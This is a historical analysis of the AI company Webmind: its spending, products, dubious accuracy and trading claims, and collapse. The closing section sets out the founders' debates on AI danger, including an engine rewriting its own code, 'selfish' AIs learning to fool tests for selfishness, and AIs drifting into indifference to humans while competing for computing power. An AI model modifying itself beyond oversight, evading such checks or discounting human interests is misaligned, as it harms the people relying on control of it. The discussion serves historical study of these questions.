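The company had more than 50 staff in April 1999 and 105 in June 2000. Goertzel puts the peak at 130, which the company most likely reached in the second half of 2000. Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Ben Goertzel*, a later biography, gives "120+" employees, which is consistent with his figure.

The figure of about 50 covers only the people working on the AI Engine. Some of them were among the 60 in Brazil, but the Brazilian office also worked on the search engine and the document classifier. At the peak, then, roughly 80 of the 130 staff worked on products, sales, management and support. Goertzel's résumé claimed more than 80 "direct reports", which is more than anyone can supervise personally, so he must have been counting everyone in the departments he ran, which included research, product development and sales.

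Nobody published the size of each investment, but these staff numbers give a rough idea of when the company spent its money. The estimate below divides up the $21 million that Goertzel said the company raised. It assumes that the staff grew steadily between the known figures, from six in early 1998 to 130 at the end, and that spending was proportional to the number of staff.

| Period | Average staff | Years of work | Estimated spending |
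|---|---|---|---|
| January 1998 to April 1999 | 28 | 35 | $3.3 million |
| April 1999 to June 2000 | 78 | 90 | $8.5 million |
| June 2000 to March 2001 | 118 | 98 | $9.2 million |

The true figures must differ, since a programmer in Brazil probably cost less than one in New York, the founders may have taken little pay at first, and the company laid people off in its last weeks. It also ran up debts on top of the money it raised. Even so, the company almost certainly spent most of its money after Siciliano arrived. By the middle of 2000 it was probably spending more than $800,000 a month, so the sum that had once supported six people for three months would have lasted only days.

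## Selling parts of the unfinished system

The company planned to pay for its research by selling pieces of the AI Engine while it built the rest. For this to work, the pieces had to be useful by themselves, quick to finish and easy to sell. Goertzel also expected these customers to become the first users of the real AI.

His own distinction between building an ability by itself and building it into a mind gave a reason to doubt that the company could sell parts of the system as cheap by-products of the research. If he was right, it would have to rebuild most pieces of the AI Engine before it could sell them.

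At first the company offered Webmind as a general tool for business. Goertzel wrote that "no business intelligence problem lies outside its domain", and his white paper described how it could choose people for a firm to advertise to. Webmind would load census records, build links between similar households, and then treat the firm's best customers like search queries. The households that became most active in response would be the best prospects.

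By late 1998 Pazer had cancelled a packaged program for managing a firm's knowledge, telling Rogers that nobody was making money from such products. She planned to supply Webmind to financial firms, online information vendors and network service companies, which would provide the data, the customers and the support staff.

### How the Market Predictor read the news

The Market Predictor was Pazer's idea. On Wall Street she had seen mathematical analysts study charts in one room while people like her read the news in another, and she wanted a program that did both. Goertzel explained how it worked, using the Dow Jones share index as his example:

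1. The system stored the index in one node and a dated series of market reports in others.
2. An actor searched Webmind's concepts for one whose relevance to each day's news was a useful signal for trading.
3. The system turned that concept into a "text indicator", a series of numbers with one value for each day.
4. A form of simulated evolution combined text indicators with ordinary ones, such as moving averages of the price, into rules for buying and selling.

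Suppose the concept is "trade dispute", and its relevance to the news rises from 0.1 on Monday to 0.8 on Tuesday. A rule might be to sell if the relevance is above 0.6 and the index is below its average for the past 20 days.

In the early version, the AI Engine analysed the text and a separate program analysed the prices. The staff later found that a simpler system could handle the text without the rest of the engine, and that simpler system became the product.

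### What the tests reported

Goertzel published profits for five markets in the white paper. They come from a year of simulated trading, without reinvestment and with a fixed "drawdown", or fall from a previous peak.

| Market | Correct direction, without text | Correct direction, with text | Yearly profit, without text | Yearly profit, with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones | 63.5% | 90.0% | 63.8% | 172.3% |
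| Eurodollar futures | 53.5% | 81.3% | 22.9% | 134.4% |
| Yen futures | 59.0% | 83.3% | 35.4% | 118.3% |
| US Treasury bond futures | 53.7% | 68.2% | 7.8% | 95.8% |
| Cocoa futures | 60.9% | 82.5% | 19.9% | 30.6% |

These are probably the tests that Rogers reported, or an earlier version of them. He also had five models, and the 1,128% gain in profit on Treasury bonds matches the top of his range. But he put the bottom of the range at 300%, and three of the five markets here had smaller gains: 234% on the yen, 170% on the Dow and 54% on cocoa.

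The results without text are suspicious too. Goertzel described those methods as standard, so other traders had them. If they could predict the direction of the Dow 63.5% of the time, many traders would have profited from them, and their trading would soon have removed the pattern. More likely, the team tested the models on some of the same data it had used to tune them.

Searching through many concepts makes this mistake easy. Suppose a program tries 1,000 worthless indicators on 250 days of past prices. The best will probably be right on about 60% of the days, purely by luck. If each indicator produces only 20 trades, the best will probably be right on about 17 of them, or 85%. Adding text gave the Market Predictor many more indicators to choose from and reduced the number of trades, so its reported success rate could have risen even if the news had no predictive value.

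### How long it takes to prove an edge

A fair test uses only forecasts made before the outcome is known, and it can take a very long time. Suppose a system predicts each day whether a market will rise or fall, and in the long run is right 53% of the time. Somebody who guesses will be right 50% of the time on average, but the result over n days will vary by chance, with a standard error of 50 ÷ √n percentage points. A common rule is to take a record seriously only if it is at least two standard errors better than chance. For a record of 53%, this means:

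2 × 50 ÷ √n = 3, so n ≈ 1,111

Markets are open on about 250 days a year, so the test takes almost four and a half years, longer than the company had paid staff. Even then, the system has only a 50% chance of passing, because luck is as likely to push its record below 53% as above it. An 80% chance of passing requires about 2,240 forecasts, or nine years.

The time needed falls quickly as the hit rate rises:

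| Hit rate | Forecasts needed | Time, at one a day |
|---|---|---|
| 53% | 1,111 | 4.4 years |
| 55% | 400 | 19 months |
| 60% | 100 | 5 months |
| 80% | about 12 | under 3 weeks |

A small edge can still be valuable. If the market moves by 1% on an average day, a system that is right about the direction 53% of the time gains about 0.06% a day, or 15% a year. But if trading costs 0.05% a day, only 2.5% a year is left.

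Goertzel wrote that the Market Predictor was nearly impossible to sell because the market was full of frauds and of clever people who had fooled themselves. To see why this worried buyers, suppose 1,000 people offer forecasting systems, and ten of the systems are right 53% of the time while the rest only guess. After 1,111 days, about five of the ten good systems will have been right at least 53% of the time, but so will more than 20 of the worthless ones. A buyer who picks one of these successful systems has about a four in five chance of getting a worthless one.

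This explains why a seller with a small edge would struggle, but the company's reported edge was large. The white paper gave an average hit rate of 81%, and at that rate a few weeks of daily forecasts would have been enough to impress a sceptic. The Market Predictor may have traded too rarely for such a quick demonstration, or its real hit rate may have been much lower.

Pazer told Rogers that if a handful of firms adopted Webmind, others might come to see it as crucial for keeping up. That sales argument works for most office software, but a trading signal usually loses value as more firms use it, because they all try to buy or sell at the same time.

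Even with Siciliano as chief executive, potential customers listened with interest but did not pay. His reputation and connections eventually helped to set up a small hedge fund that traded on the Market Predictor's forecasts. In its closing notice, Webmind reported that the fund had made "a healthy profit" during the recent market turmoil, but gave no rate of return, dates or amount invested. The company planned to enlarge the fund once it had a longer record, which suggests that its record was still short. A profit over a few months would be weak evidence that the forecasts worked, because a fund that traded at random would also have a fair chance of making one.

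### From market signals to readable messages

Early in 1999 the company began looking for a product that would be easier to sell than the Market Predictor. Investors were posting huge numbers of messages about shares on internet message boards, and most were not worth reading. The staff thought the Market Predictor could find the good ones by showing users the messages it relied on for its forecasts.

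This worked badly. If 100 people wrote "Microsoft sucks" on the same day, the number of messages might help to predict the share price, but nobody would want to read all 100. A reader wants a message that contains something new, and such a message may have no measurable effect on the market.

The staff therefore wrote a different program, called NewsCruncher, to sort messages into categories. The company spent a lot of time trying to sell it and attracted much interest, but Goertzel wrote that a sale "never quite happened". The managers decided that financial message boards were too specialized, and turned the program into the Webmind Classification System, a toolkit for sorting any kind of document. For example, it could sort news stories into sport, medicine and agriculture, or messages about a company into "bullish" (expecting its shares to rise) and "bearish" (expecting them to fall).

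The Classification System was slow to finish and to sell. Work on it began in early 1999, and Webmind learned how to sell it only gradually during 2000. After a sale, the company's engineers and scientists often spent weeks or months with the customer's data, working out how best to use the software. For a long time the company did not charge for this work. Goertzel later concluded that it could have earned as much as the licences.

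### NetCurrents and the other customers

Goertzel mentioned a few customers for the Classification System: some internet companies and the US office of a major Swiss bank that he did not name. Both UBS, Siciliano's former employer, and Credit Suisse fit the description.

The best-documented customer is NetCurrents, a former television production company in Beverly Hills that had moved into monitoring what people wrote online about its clients. Its filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission are valuable evidence because NetCurrents wrote them for its own investors and had no reason to flatter a supplier. According to NetCurrents' *Form SB-2 Registration Statement* (2001), the two companies announced an alliance in June 2000, and NetCurrents used Webmind's technology in two products:

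- AgencyFacts, released in August 2000, analysed financial message boards for investor relations agencies.
- PR Manager, planned for April 2001, did similar work for public relations firms and also covered opinions of companies' products.

NetCurrents employed people it called Internet Strategists to read and assess what its searches found. It said Webmind's software let it monitor and analyse more material without hiring many more of them. This is good evidence that at least one piece of Webmind's technology was useful by itself. NetCurrents, Webmind's best-known customer, had therefore bought the general toolkit to do much the same job as NewsCruncher, which Webmind's managers had thought too specialized.

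One result was a public web page that showed the "buzz" about companies listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange. For each company, the software sorted recent messages into bullish and bearish, and the page showed which group was larger.

Other firms were meant to bring AgencyFacts to a much larger audience. Thomson Financial, which sold services to investor relations departments, had more than 3,500 clients, and NetCurrents expected to introduce a version to 500 of those clients a month, starting in August 2000. Thomson then changed its management, and the plan was delayed. By February 2001 NetCurrents had received only the names of the first 500 clients and was planning to launch in March.

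NetCurrents was too small to support Webmind. In 2000 it lost $8.36 million on revenue of $1.67 million, of which about $1.3 million came from its internet business. If it had paid Webmind a tenth of that internet revenue, the money would have covered about five days of work at Webmind's likely rate of spending that year. NetCurrents also found that its clients lost interest in financial message boards as share prices fell.

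NetCurrents was soon looking for another supplier. On 28 February 2001, more than a month before Webmind closed, it signed a letter of intent to buy MindfulEye, a Vancouver company whose software also assessed the mood of online messages. NetCurrents expected to pay $4 million in shares and to save the cost of licensing similar technology, according to its *Form 10-QSB* (2001) for the first quarter.

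The purchase fell through in July. NetCurrents told investors in its second-quarter *Form 10-QSB* (2001) that PR Manager was ready to sell, provided it could keep using the artificial intelligence of either Webmind or MindfulEye. Internet News' *NetCurrents Scores Real-Time Technology Patent* quotes a statement, from about the same time, that an AI engine for judging sentiment was a key component of the firm's main product. NetCurrents evidently needed such software but thought either supplier could provide it.

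### Was the classifier 98% accurate?

Goertzel claimed that the Classification System was 98% accurate and that other products were only 40 to 60% accurate. This is hard to reconcile with MindfulEye's appeal to NetCurrents. NetCurrents had other reasons to buy a supplier, including cost, but a firm that sold analysis of messages would surely have hesitated to replace a nearly perfect classifier with one that was wrong about half the time.

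No test supporting the claim has come to light, and the figure for rival products means little without the number of categories. With two equally common categories, such as bullish and bearish, random guessing is right 50% of the time, so products that scored 40 to 60% would have been useless. With 20 equally common categories, guessing is right 5% of the time, and 60% would be a respectable result. The mix of documents also matters. If 98 out of 100 messages are not about Microsoft, a program that labels every message "not about Microsoft" is 98% accurate without having learned anything.

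Each customer's data took weeks of work, so another possible explanation is that the company's scientists had adapted the Classification System to a set of documents before it reached 98%. The rival products may have had no such help.

In July 2000, Inxight Software released a competing program that combined analysis of language with patented mathematical methods to sort web pages, e-mail and other documents, according to Gilbane's *Inxight Announces Categorizer* (2000). In an undated review, eWeek tested three other classifiers, from Applied Semantics, Interwoven and Thunderstone, and found that all gave excellent results. The versions it tested may have been newer than the products Goertzel had in mind, but the results make it less likely that rivals in general were as poor as he thought.

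eWeek's *Data by Design* describes what a fairer comparison involves. The magazine gave each vendor the same three collections of documents: material from a university science course, government papers on health and insurance, and more than 1,000 documents by its own analysts. It also supplied suggested categories and examples for training, and asked the vendors to show each step of their work.

Goertzel was puzzled that better accuracy had not led to more sales, and put much of the blame on marketing. But some customers may not have needed a very accurate classifier. Suppose there are 1,000 messages about a company, 600 bullish and 400 bearish. A classifier that labels 98% of each kind correctly will count about 596 as bullish. One that labels only 70% of each kind correctly will count about 540, because many of its mistakes cancel out. The buzz page would have shown "bullish" in both cases.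 Accuracy matters more to a customer who has to find a particular document, such as a bank looking for a customer's complaint.

### Search and recommendations

The company also developed a search engine for document collections. Goertzel wrote that the staff believed it was the best in the world, and Webmind promised "extremely high-precision search". Precision is the share of results that are relevant. A search engine can achieve high precision by returning only a few safe results and missing many relevant documents, so high precision alone is weak evidence of a good search engine. The company published neither the engine's precision nor how many of the relevant documents it found.

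The Recommendation System was a simpler product for online shops. It accepted vague requests, such as "a cheap computer with a very big monitor and a moderately fast processor". An ordinary database search needs exact limits and might reject a suitable computer for being a few dollars too expensive. A program that treats "cheap" as a matter of degree can still suggest that computer if the monitor is good enough.

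### Rule exportation

The AI Engine was slow, so the company relied on a technique it called "rule exportation" to make some use of it in products. The engine analyzed a collection of documents in advance and produced a list of rules about how words and concepts were related. Goertzel compared the list to a very intelligent thesaurus. A much simpler program could then use the rules to index documents for searching, classification or market prediction.

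Suppose the engine spends a weekend analyzing reports about the oil industry, finds that OPEC is closely related to the oil price, and exports this as a rule. When the search product later indexes a story that mentions OPEC but not the oil price, it uses the rule to add "oil price" to the story's entry. Somebody who searches for "oil price" will then find the story without waiting for the engine to analyze the request. The company has to run the slow analysis only once, however many people use the result.

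This was a sensible solution, but it left out most of what was supposed to make Webmind special. In the search system Goertzel had described in the white paper, each query became a node, built links to other nodes and spread activation through a network that was always reorganizing itself. With exported rules, the product only looked up relationships the engine had found earlier. It could not reason about an unusual request or learn from it, and the engine had to study new documents before the rules could change.

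The rules may still have been better than those from simpler methods. A program can also discover that "OPEC" and "oil price" are related by counting how often they appear in the same documents, which takes far less computing. To justify using the AI Engine, the company needed to show that the engine's rules improved search or classification more than these counts did, but Goertzel reported no such comparison.

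The Classification System also combined some code from the AI Engine with other software, so when Intelligenesis was hiring in June 2000, it could truthfully advertise that its products used "Webmind components". But most of the engine's abilities never reached a customer. Goertzel wrote that the code had dozens of capabilities that none of the products used, and that the AI staff had never explained very well to their business colleagues what it could do.

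## Running out of money, and why

In the summer of 2000 the managers thought they had secured the company's future. An overseas media company, which Goertzel did not name, was going to invest several million dollars, connect Webmind's software to its computer systems and help sell it in its home country. Until the money arrived, Siciliano and his associates would keep paying the bills.

### Customers stop buying

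Technology shares had been falling since April. Funding then ran short in September, with mass layoffs and bankruptcies, according to *Silicon Alleys Vanishing Act*, an eWeek article about New York's internet companies. Pseudo.com, an online entertainment network, filed for bankruptcy, and another New York internet company bought its assets for $2 million. The advertising firm 24/7 Media laid off 100 people.

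Webmind lost customers as well as investors because of the crash. According to Goertzel, most of the internet companies that had been interested in its products were now laying off staff and could not buy anything. Larger companies put off decisions until the economic outlook became clearer.

Filings by NetCurrents, a Webmind customer, show the same collapse. NetCurrents' shares closed at $11.06 on 27 March 2000 and at $0.14 on 9 April 2001. The company raised $9.9 million in the first quarter of 2000 and nothing in the first quarter of 2001. In its report for that quarter, it blamed a fall in direct sales on its clients' "financial misfortune" and on delays to one of its own products. By the end of June it had $46,889 in cash.

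### Eight months of talks

The negotiations with the media company lasted eight months, mostly over points that Goertzel considered trivial. He and his colleagues tried and failed to speed up the talks. They also approached other investors, including ordinary American venture capital firms, but "not quite as avidly as we should have".

Meanwhile the company kept hiring. In January 2001 Webmind advertised for a German-language specialist to start immediately, and would consider applicants in Boston and Frankfurt. A few days later Goertzel was looking for a mathematician. According to the closing notice, the Market Predictor had forecast the poor market conditions. If so, the managers do not seem to have used the forecast to plan the company's spending.

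Waiting eight months cost the company about $7.4 million, roughly a third of all the money it ever raised. This figure assumes an average staff of 118 at about $94,000 a year each, including a share of the rent and other overheads, based on the earlier estimate of how the company spent its $21 million.

Then the media company withdrew. According to Webmind, it was already arranging to wire the money. The managers offered to concede every disputed point, and even to change their business to suit the investor, but it was no longer interested. Goertzel never learned why, and supposed that the state of the American technology industry had frightened it off. He gave no date for the withdrawal, but it probably came in February or early March 2001, because eight months from the summer of 2000 would end between February and April, and the layoffs began about a month before the company closed.

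### The last investors

Some people told Goertzel that the company was dead at that point, and he later thought they were probably right. But the managers lined up more money from Siciliano's friends and hired several experienced salespeople from another company that had just gone bankrupt. A large part of the new funding then fell through when the press reported what Goertzel called a minor scandal about one of the investors. He did not name the investor or say what the scandal was.

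The closing notice does not mention this second failure and blames only the media company. Goertzel's essay is probably the more complete account, since a notice meant to reassure customers and attract new backers was a poor place to mention a scandal. But both documents come from his website, so neither independently confirms the other.

The company's debts made it harder to find a replacement investor. Suppose it owed $2 million and an investor offered $3 million. Two-thirds of the money would go to creditors, and the remaining $1 million would pay 130 staff for about a month. As the search went on, the debts grew, leaving less of any new investment to fund the company's work.

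### Layoffs and closure

The layoffs came in rounds, a week or two apart. Before each one, Goertzel and the other technical managers spent about two days deciding whom to lay off. Many of the people they considered were their friends, and some managers had to lay off their own roommates. People who narrowly survived one round usually lost their jobs in the next. Goertzel found it hard to discuss code with programmers when he knew they would lose their jobs the next day and could not tell them.

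Foreign staff in New York who lost their jobs might have to leave the country, because an H-1B visa depends on the employer that sponsors it. The company sold its office computers cheaply, and people took their belongings home so that another firm could rent the space.

The staff in Brazil knew much less about what was happening. They were still working long hours on the AI Engine and the search engine when the New York office e-mailed them a couple of short paragraphs to say that this was everyone's last day.

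In its closing notice, Webmind said it was "extremely likely" to file for Chapter 7 bankruptcy in mid-April. Under Chapter 7 of the American bankruptcy code, a trustee sells a company's assets and divides the proceeds among its creditors. Cognitive Bioscience's *Business Plan Executive Summary* (2001), which Goertzel circulated for a new venture on 23 June, described Webmind as "recently dissolved". But in another statement from about that time, he wrote that the bankruptcy process was not finished. No record of the filing, or of what the creditors received, has been found.

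### What $21 million could pay for

Goertzel wrote that the company had made "all kinds of" mistakes, and that any ranking of them would be subjective. No former colleague or investor seems to have published a rival account, so the only way to test his explanations is to check them against one another, the few outside documents and some simple arithmetic.

The table uses the estimate of $94,000 per employee to show how long $21 million would last a company with no income.

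| Staff | Cost per year | How long the money lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | $4.2 million | 5 years |
| 70 | $6.6 million | 3 years 2 months |
| 100 | $9.4 million | 2 years 3 months |
| 130 | $12.2 million | 1 year 9 months |

The company had paid an average of just under 70 staff for a little over three years, so it closed about when its money would be expected to run out. To support 130 people from sales, it needed about $12 million a year. It had found a few customers, but if a typical licence brought in $100,000 (an invented figure), it needed more than 120 new ones every year, or about 60 if it also charged each customer another $100,000 for help.

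Goertzel later wished he had secured five years of funding at the start. Chip designers sometimes get this kind of funding because investors accept that a new chip takes years. But $21 million would have paid 45 people for five years, and the AI team had at most 50. The company therefore raised nearly enough for the project he wished he had run, but spent much of it on a larger business that was supposed to pay for the research.

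A smaller company might still have failed. The $21 million came in stages, and some investors might have refused to support a laboratory with nothing to sell. And as Goertzel noted, chip companies start from a well-understood overall design, which nobody had for a thinking machine. Still, 45 people could have kept working until early 2003, well past the planned completion date of mid-2002.

### Bad luck and the crash

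Goertzel believed that the company would have been "alive and well" if its key backer had not withdrawn at the last minute. Webmind was unlucky to lose two sets of investors within weeks. But a $5 million round would have covered only about five months at the peak payroll, or less after paying any debts. Goertzel claimed only that the round would have given the company a fighting chance.

The company had also left itself exposed to this kind of luck by not keeping enough cash in reserve. He wrote that a new investor normally takes at least 90 days to pay, while the company "needed to pay people tomorrow". A reserve of about $3 million would have kept it running at full strength for those 90 days. In 1999 the Chicago investors had offered the founders a larger reserve than that, but the founders had tried to talk them out of it.

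The crash is a better explanation because it affected buyers and investors at the same time, and there is evidence for it from outside the company. It explains when the company closed, but the lack of income began earlier. Webmind had been unable to sell the Market Predictor during the boom, and had few customers for anything when shares began to fall. Without the boom, it might never have raised enough money to hire 130 people.

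### Slow research, and the comparison with Cyc

Goertzel wrote that if the AI Engine had been able to hold a human-level conversation by early 1999, the business would have done well, or at least a large software firm would have bought it. He denied that the team could have worked much faster. Research involves dead ends, and he thought the team had been right to back out of them, even though this delayed parts the company could have sold.

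Goertzel cited Cyc as evidence that a company can survive slow research. The project was still running in 2001, after 17 years. It had produced a very large database of common-sense knowledge and a few obscure products, but no thinking program and nothing that sold widely. By his account, it had less to show than Webmind did.

Cyc shows that an AI project can outlast its early promises by many years, though Goertzel admitted he did not know how it had stayed funded. Cyc began in a research consortium that American technology companies funded jointly. About ten years later it became a separate company, Cycorp, which did a good deal of research for the US government. Cyc's sponsors were therefore paying for research, while Webmind's investors hoped the company would make them rich.

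Cyc was also more useful than Webmind while unfinished. A database with half the planned facts can still answer some questions, and each new fact adds a little. Webmind's modules had to run together, at a reasonable speed and with suitable settings, before the engine could do what made it special. Webmind therefore needed long-term funding even more than Cyc did, which weakens Goertzel's claim that slow research did not have to be fatal. The company could have survived slow research with other sponsors or a much smaller payroll, but it had neither.

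### Products, marketing and distance

Goertzel regretted that the company never found a "sufficiently sexy" product based on the AI Engine's code. He thought better cooperation between researchers, product developers and marketing staff might have produced one. But the company had tried several products in about three years, and each time it changed direction it had to start looking for customers again. It may have needed to stay with one product longer rather than find another.

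His biggest lesson was "it's the marketing, stupid". He had seen firms grow rich from poor search and classification software while firms with better software struggled, and he wished he had hired imaginative marketers, even in place of a few scientists. His own essay includes a good objection to this, which is that some internet companies raised $50 million, spent $20 million of it on a single Super Bowl advertisement and still failed. Webmind had also had more publicity than most start-ups. Articles in two national newspapers had helped it find investors, but they did not bring in customers.

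The marketing explanation also assumes that customers would have found Webmind's software clearly better if they had understood it. NetCurrents understood the software, because it had built products on it. By 10 July 2001, according to Internet News, NetCurrents had a perpetual licence for MindfulEye's classifier, which a NetCurrents vice-president called "superior technology". Executives tend to praise what their firm has just bought, and Webmind's closure had left NetCurrents little choice. But NetCurrents evidently could replace Webmind's software within about three months.

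Having staff so spread out probably mattered least. It slowed the work, and the isolation of the Brazilian office shows how poor communication between offices could be. But hiring abroad also brought in much of the company's best talent, probably for less money. Goertzel's remark that the company had been "somewhat fragmented anyway" suggests a more serious division, between the people building the AI Engine and everyone else.

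### "¾ finished"

That division became obvious at the end. Some staff who had not worked closely on the AI Engine were annoyed that so much time, money and effort had gone into it. The engineers thought it absurd to stop when the machine was, in Goertzel's phrase, "¾ finished". Goertzel, who agreed with the engineers, is the only source for both opinions.

The engineers knew the software best and were sincere enough to work without pay. By Webmind's count, more than 30 of the Brazilian staff, including product engineers, were still working after the closure. But people who have spent years on a project are often poor judges of how much remains, and these engineers had believed in 1999, and again in late 2000, that they were almost finished. They also did not all agree, and two of the technical staff left to build thinking machines of their own because they found the AI Engine too complicated.

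The AI team's colleagues could point to three years of spending and very little revenue. Their complaint was fairest for 1998, when the company was small and most of its work was on the engine. By the peak, most of the staff worked outside the AI team, so most of the payroll probably went to the side of the business meant to bring in money.

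## How the founders thought about danger

Within a couple of years of completing version 1.0 of the AI Engine, Goertzel planned to let it rewrite its own source code, so that each improvement would make it better at finding the next. He thought this could bring on the Singularity, the point at which technology changes too fast for people to follow or predict.

### Teaching the engine to rewrite itself

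In his overview of the design, Goertzel described four steps:

1. Somebody, most likely his own team, builds a fairly intelligent program that people can teach and talk to.
2. Its teachers instruct it in programming languages, algorithms and ways of organizing data.
3. It writes simple programs and makes them more efficient.
4. After enough practice in software engineering, mathematics and AI, it begins to improve itself.

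He called the result a "hard takeoff", but expected the rise to superhuman intelligence to take a few years, not minutes. He thought an internet program would learn programming more easily than it would learn about the weather or politics, because it would have no direct contact with either of those.

The engine would need a clear representation of its own Java code, which Goertzel hoped to get from friends at Supercompilers LLC. They were developing a Java "supercompiler", a program that works out what another program can do and then writes a faster version. If a program contains a routine for raising a number to any power but only uses it for squares, a supercompiler can replace the routine with a single multiplication. It finds such shortcuts by mapping the program's possible states and the steps between them. Goertzel wanted to turn these maps into nodes and links so that the engine could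 reason about its own code much as it reasoned about other subjects.

The system would also have to understand why its programmers had written the code as they did. Goertzel proposed encoding knowledge about algorithms in Mizar, a formal language for mathematics, but admitted that he would start on this only if he had unlimited staff. In April 2001 he presented the plan to SL4, a mailing list about the Singularity. Patrick McCuller replied that people had been working on Mizar for 28 years and still had a long way to go, and that the language was not sophisticated enough for computer science.

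The engine would have started to rewrite itself between early 2004 and spring 2005, according to Goertzel's forecasts. Yet in a book chapter he posted in October 2000, he had put this "a decade or so" away. He may have written the chapter some years earlier, but he made the more optimistic forecast while looking for money to continue.

### Staff discussions of "Webmind morality"

On 1 October 2000 a member of SL4 asked Goertzel whether he worried about runaway AI. Goertzel replied that he had no big concerns about AI turning evil on its own, but did worry about evil people using it. He argued that evolution had made animals aggressive because they had to compete with one another and escape predators. Programs on the internet would succeed by being useful to people, so he saw no reason for them to become aggressive.

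He attached the chapter, which came from his forthcoming book *Creating Internet Intelligence*. In it he described long discussions of "Webmind morality" on the company's technical mailing list, alongside bug reports and new employees' questions about Java. He thought these discussions were sometimes frivolous but also important.

The staff mainly considered how a community of Webminds would behave. They started with compassion, which they could program by making a Webmind's happiness rise when those it dealt with were happy. Compassionate Webminds would have a reason to give one another good answers and share computing power. But a selfish Webmind could take the help and give nothing back. As people noticed how well it did, more of them would release selfish Webminds, and the compassionate community would fall apart.

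Goertzel considered a central authority that would allow only compassionate Webminds onto the internet. He called this "benevolent fascism" and rejected it because nobody owned the internet. The only alternative he saw was for compassionate Webminds to refuse to deal with selfish ones, even when they would have benefited from a deal.

An example with invented numbers shows when this would work. Suppose a Webmind can use one hour of processor time to save another Webmind three hours. If they all help one another once a day, each gains two hours, but a selfish one that accepts help without giving any gains three. Now suppose they refuse to help any Webmind that looks selfish, and wrongly refuse compassionate ones 10% of the time. A compassionate Webmind then gains 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 hours on average. A selfish Webmind gains more only if it escapes detection more than 60% of the time, since 0.6 ×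 3 is also 1.8.

The test for selfishness could therefore be fairly poor and still work. But Goertzel expected selfish Webminds to learn to fool it, and harmless eccentrics to suffer when they failed it. He compared the eccentrics' treatment to his own years at school. If enough outcasts joined up, they could form a rival community with its own idea of goodness, and the two communities might even try to destroy each other.

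He doubted that it would come to war, because Webminds could change much faster than people. If they found themselves too violent, they would "just rewire themselves". The weakness of this argument is that the same ability would let a Webmind remove its compassion.

### Indifference to humans

By January 2001, while the company was still hiring, Goertzel had become less reassuring. In a message dated 28 January, archived online in *Quasiperiodic Ben-blather*, he argued that AI systems might become indifferent to humans even if programmers made the first ones warm and friendly (Goertzel, 2001). He thought most AI systems would care more about success among other AI systems than about humans, just as most people find other people more interesting than animals or computers. He also expected AI systems to compete for computing power, and thought those with more initiative would be more likely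 to survive.

He was writing to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins had founded the non-profit to help bring about the Singularity and make sure it went well for people. Yudkowsky used the term "Friendly AI" for a system that stays benevolent to humans however intelligent it becomes.

Goertzel based his prediction partly on his experiments with simulated evolution, in which the starting point had little effect on the outcome. Suppose that in each generation 2% of friendly AI systems produce an indifferent successor, while only 0.5% of indifferent ones produce a friendly successor. After 99 generations, about 27% of the systems will be friendly if all of them were at first, and about 18% if none were. Over more generations, both figures approach 20%, a limit that depends only on the two rates.

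Yudkowsky asked why a friendly system would copy itself at all, and why it would let its copies be any less friendly. A system that chose its successors carefully could bring the 2% in the example close to zero. Goertzel replied that imperfect copying would come from the desire to improve. A system unsure about a change might try it on a copy of itself. He agreed that the first systems able to reproduce without human help would probably want friendly offspring, but he doubted that this would still be true of "the 99'th generation".

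None of this required hostility to humans. Goertzel imagined systems that pursued their own goals with all the resources they could get and ranked friendliness to humans as "number 5,347 on their priority list".

Four days earlier, another correspondent had told Goertzel that he was really talking about the end of the human race. Goertzel answered that this did not follow, since the arrival of humans had not been the end of other primates. The comparison is not very comforting, because gorillas now survive only where people leave them enough forest, even though people mostly did not set out to harm them.

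He also explained that he most valued humanity's intelligence, love, compassion and creativity, which he believed would flourish in later forms of life. He did not see being human as a virtue in itself, so he had less reason than Yudkowsky to regard a future without humans as a catastrophe. Some of their disagreement about danger came from this difference in values.

### What safeguards the company had

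The company discussed risk more than it prepared for it. The AI Engine's definition of happiness gave it a reason to please people, and the staff planned to adjust that definition by hand as the program matured. Goertzel's early designs for spreading the program over the internet also included encryption and decentralized control. None of these measures dealt with a program that could change its own code.

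The staff tested compassion in simulations, and Goertzel wrote that the results supported his intuition that compassion would make a group of Webminds more intelligent. This is a separate question from whether compassion would keep people safe. He added that nobody had yet built a large network of Webminds to confirm the result.

There was little immediate need for stronger precautions, because version 0.5 was too slow for its teachers to begin lessons and could not rewrite its own code.

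Goertzel is the only founder whose views on danger are well documented. No statement on the subject from those years by Pazer, Wang, the other early staff or Legg has been found. Discussions on the technical list show that others were interested too, but Goertzel summarized them without saying who had argued what.

### A slow rise or a fast one

In October 2000 Yudkowsky wrote that he and Goertzel were putting off a fuller discussion until each had read more of the other's work. He thought Goertzel was imagining a friendly AI that slowly became more intelligent and still worked within a human economy. Yudkowsky hoped to convince him that a very rapid rise in intelligence was more likely, or at least that it made sense to design for one.

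Goertzel's expectation of a slow rise came from intuition. He wrote that self-improvement would produce exponential growth, but that nobody knew the rate. In a February 2002 reply, Yudkowsky questioned whether the growth would be exponential at all. He argued that human culture had grown roughly exponentially because human brains, which stayed much the same, kept adding to a store of knowledge. A program that redesigned itself would also change the thing doing the improving, so culture's past growth was a poor guide. The program's growth might be slower than exponential at first and faster later.

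The difference could be enormous. Suppose a program takes a year to double its ability for the first time:

| Time for each later doubling | Result |
|---|---|
| The same as the one before | 32 times the original ability after five years |
| Half as long as the one before | Any number of doublings before the end of the second year |
| Twice as long as the one before | Only 16 times the original ability after 15 years |

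Neither man had data to choose between these rows. Yudkowsky's argument shows that a slow rise was not a safe assumption, but it gives no reason to think a fast one was more likely.

They also disagreed about when a program should begin to modify itself. Goertzel made self-modification the last of his four steps because he thought intelligence needed many specialized structures, which only an experienced programmer could improve. A small self-modifying program seemed to him closer to primitive artificial life than to a mind, and he thought waiting for it to become intelligent would be like repeating evolution.

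In *Milestones for GISAI* (2001), Yudkowsky described a stage of "unintelligent self-modification" that would come before general intelligence. Later the program would use its general intelligence to understand and redesign itself, and finally it would reach human levels of skill or acquire more hardware. If Yudkowsky was right, a program could be changing its own goals before it was intelligent enough for anyone to teach it about them. Under Goertzel's plan, teachers would have years to work on the program's values before it began modifying itself. Goertzel admitted that he was not completely sure Yudkowsky was wrong, but after much thought he could see no good way to make self-modification work that early.

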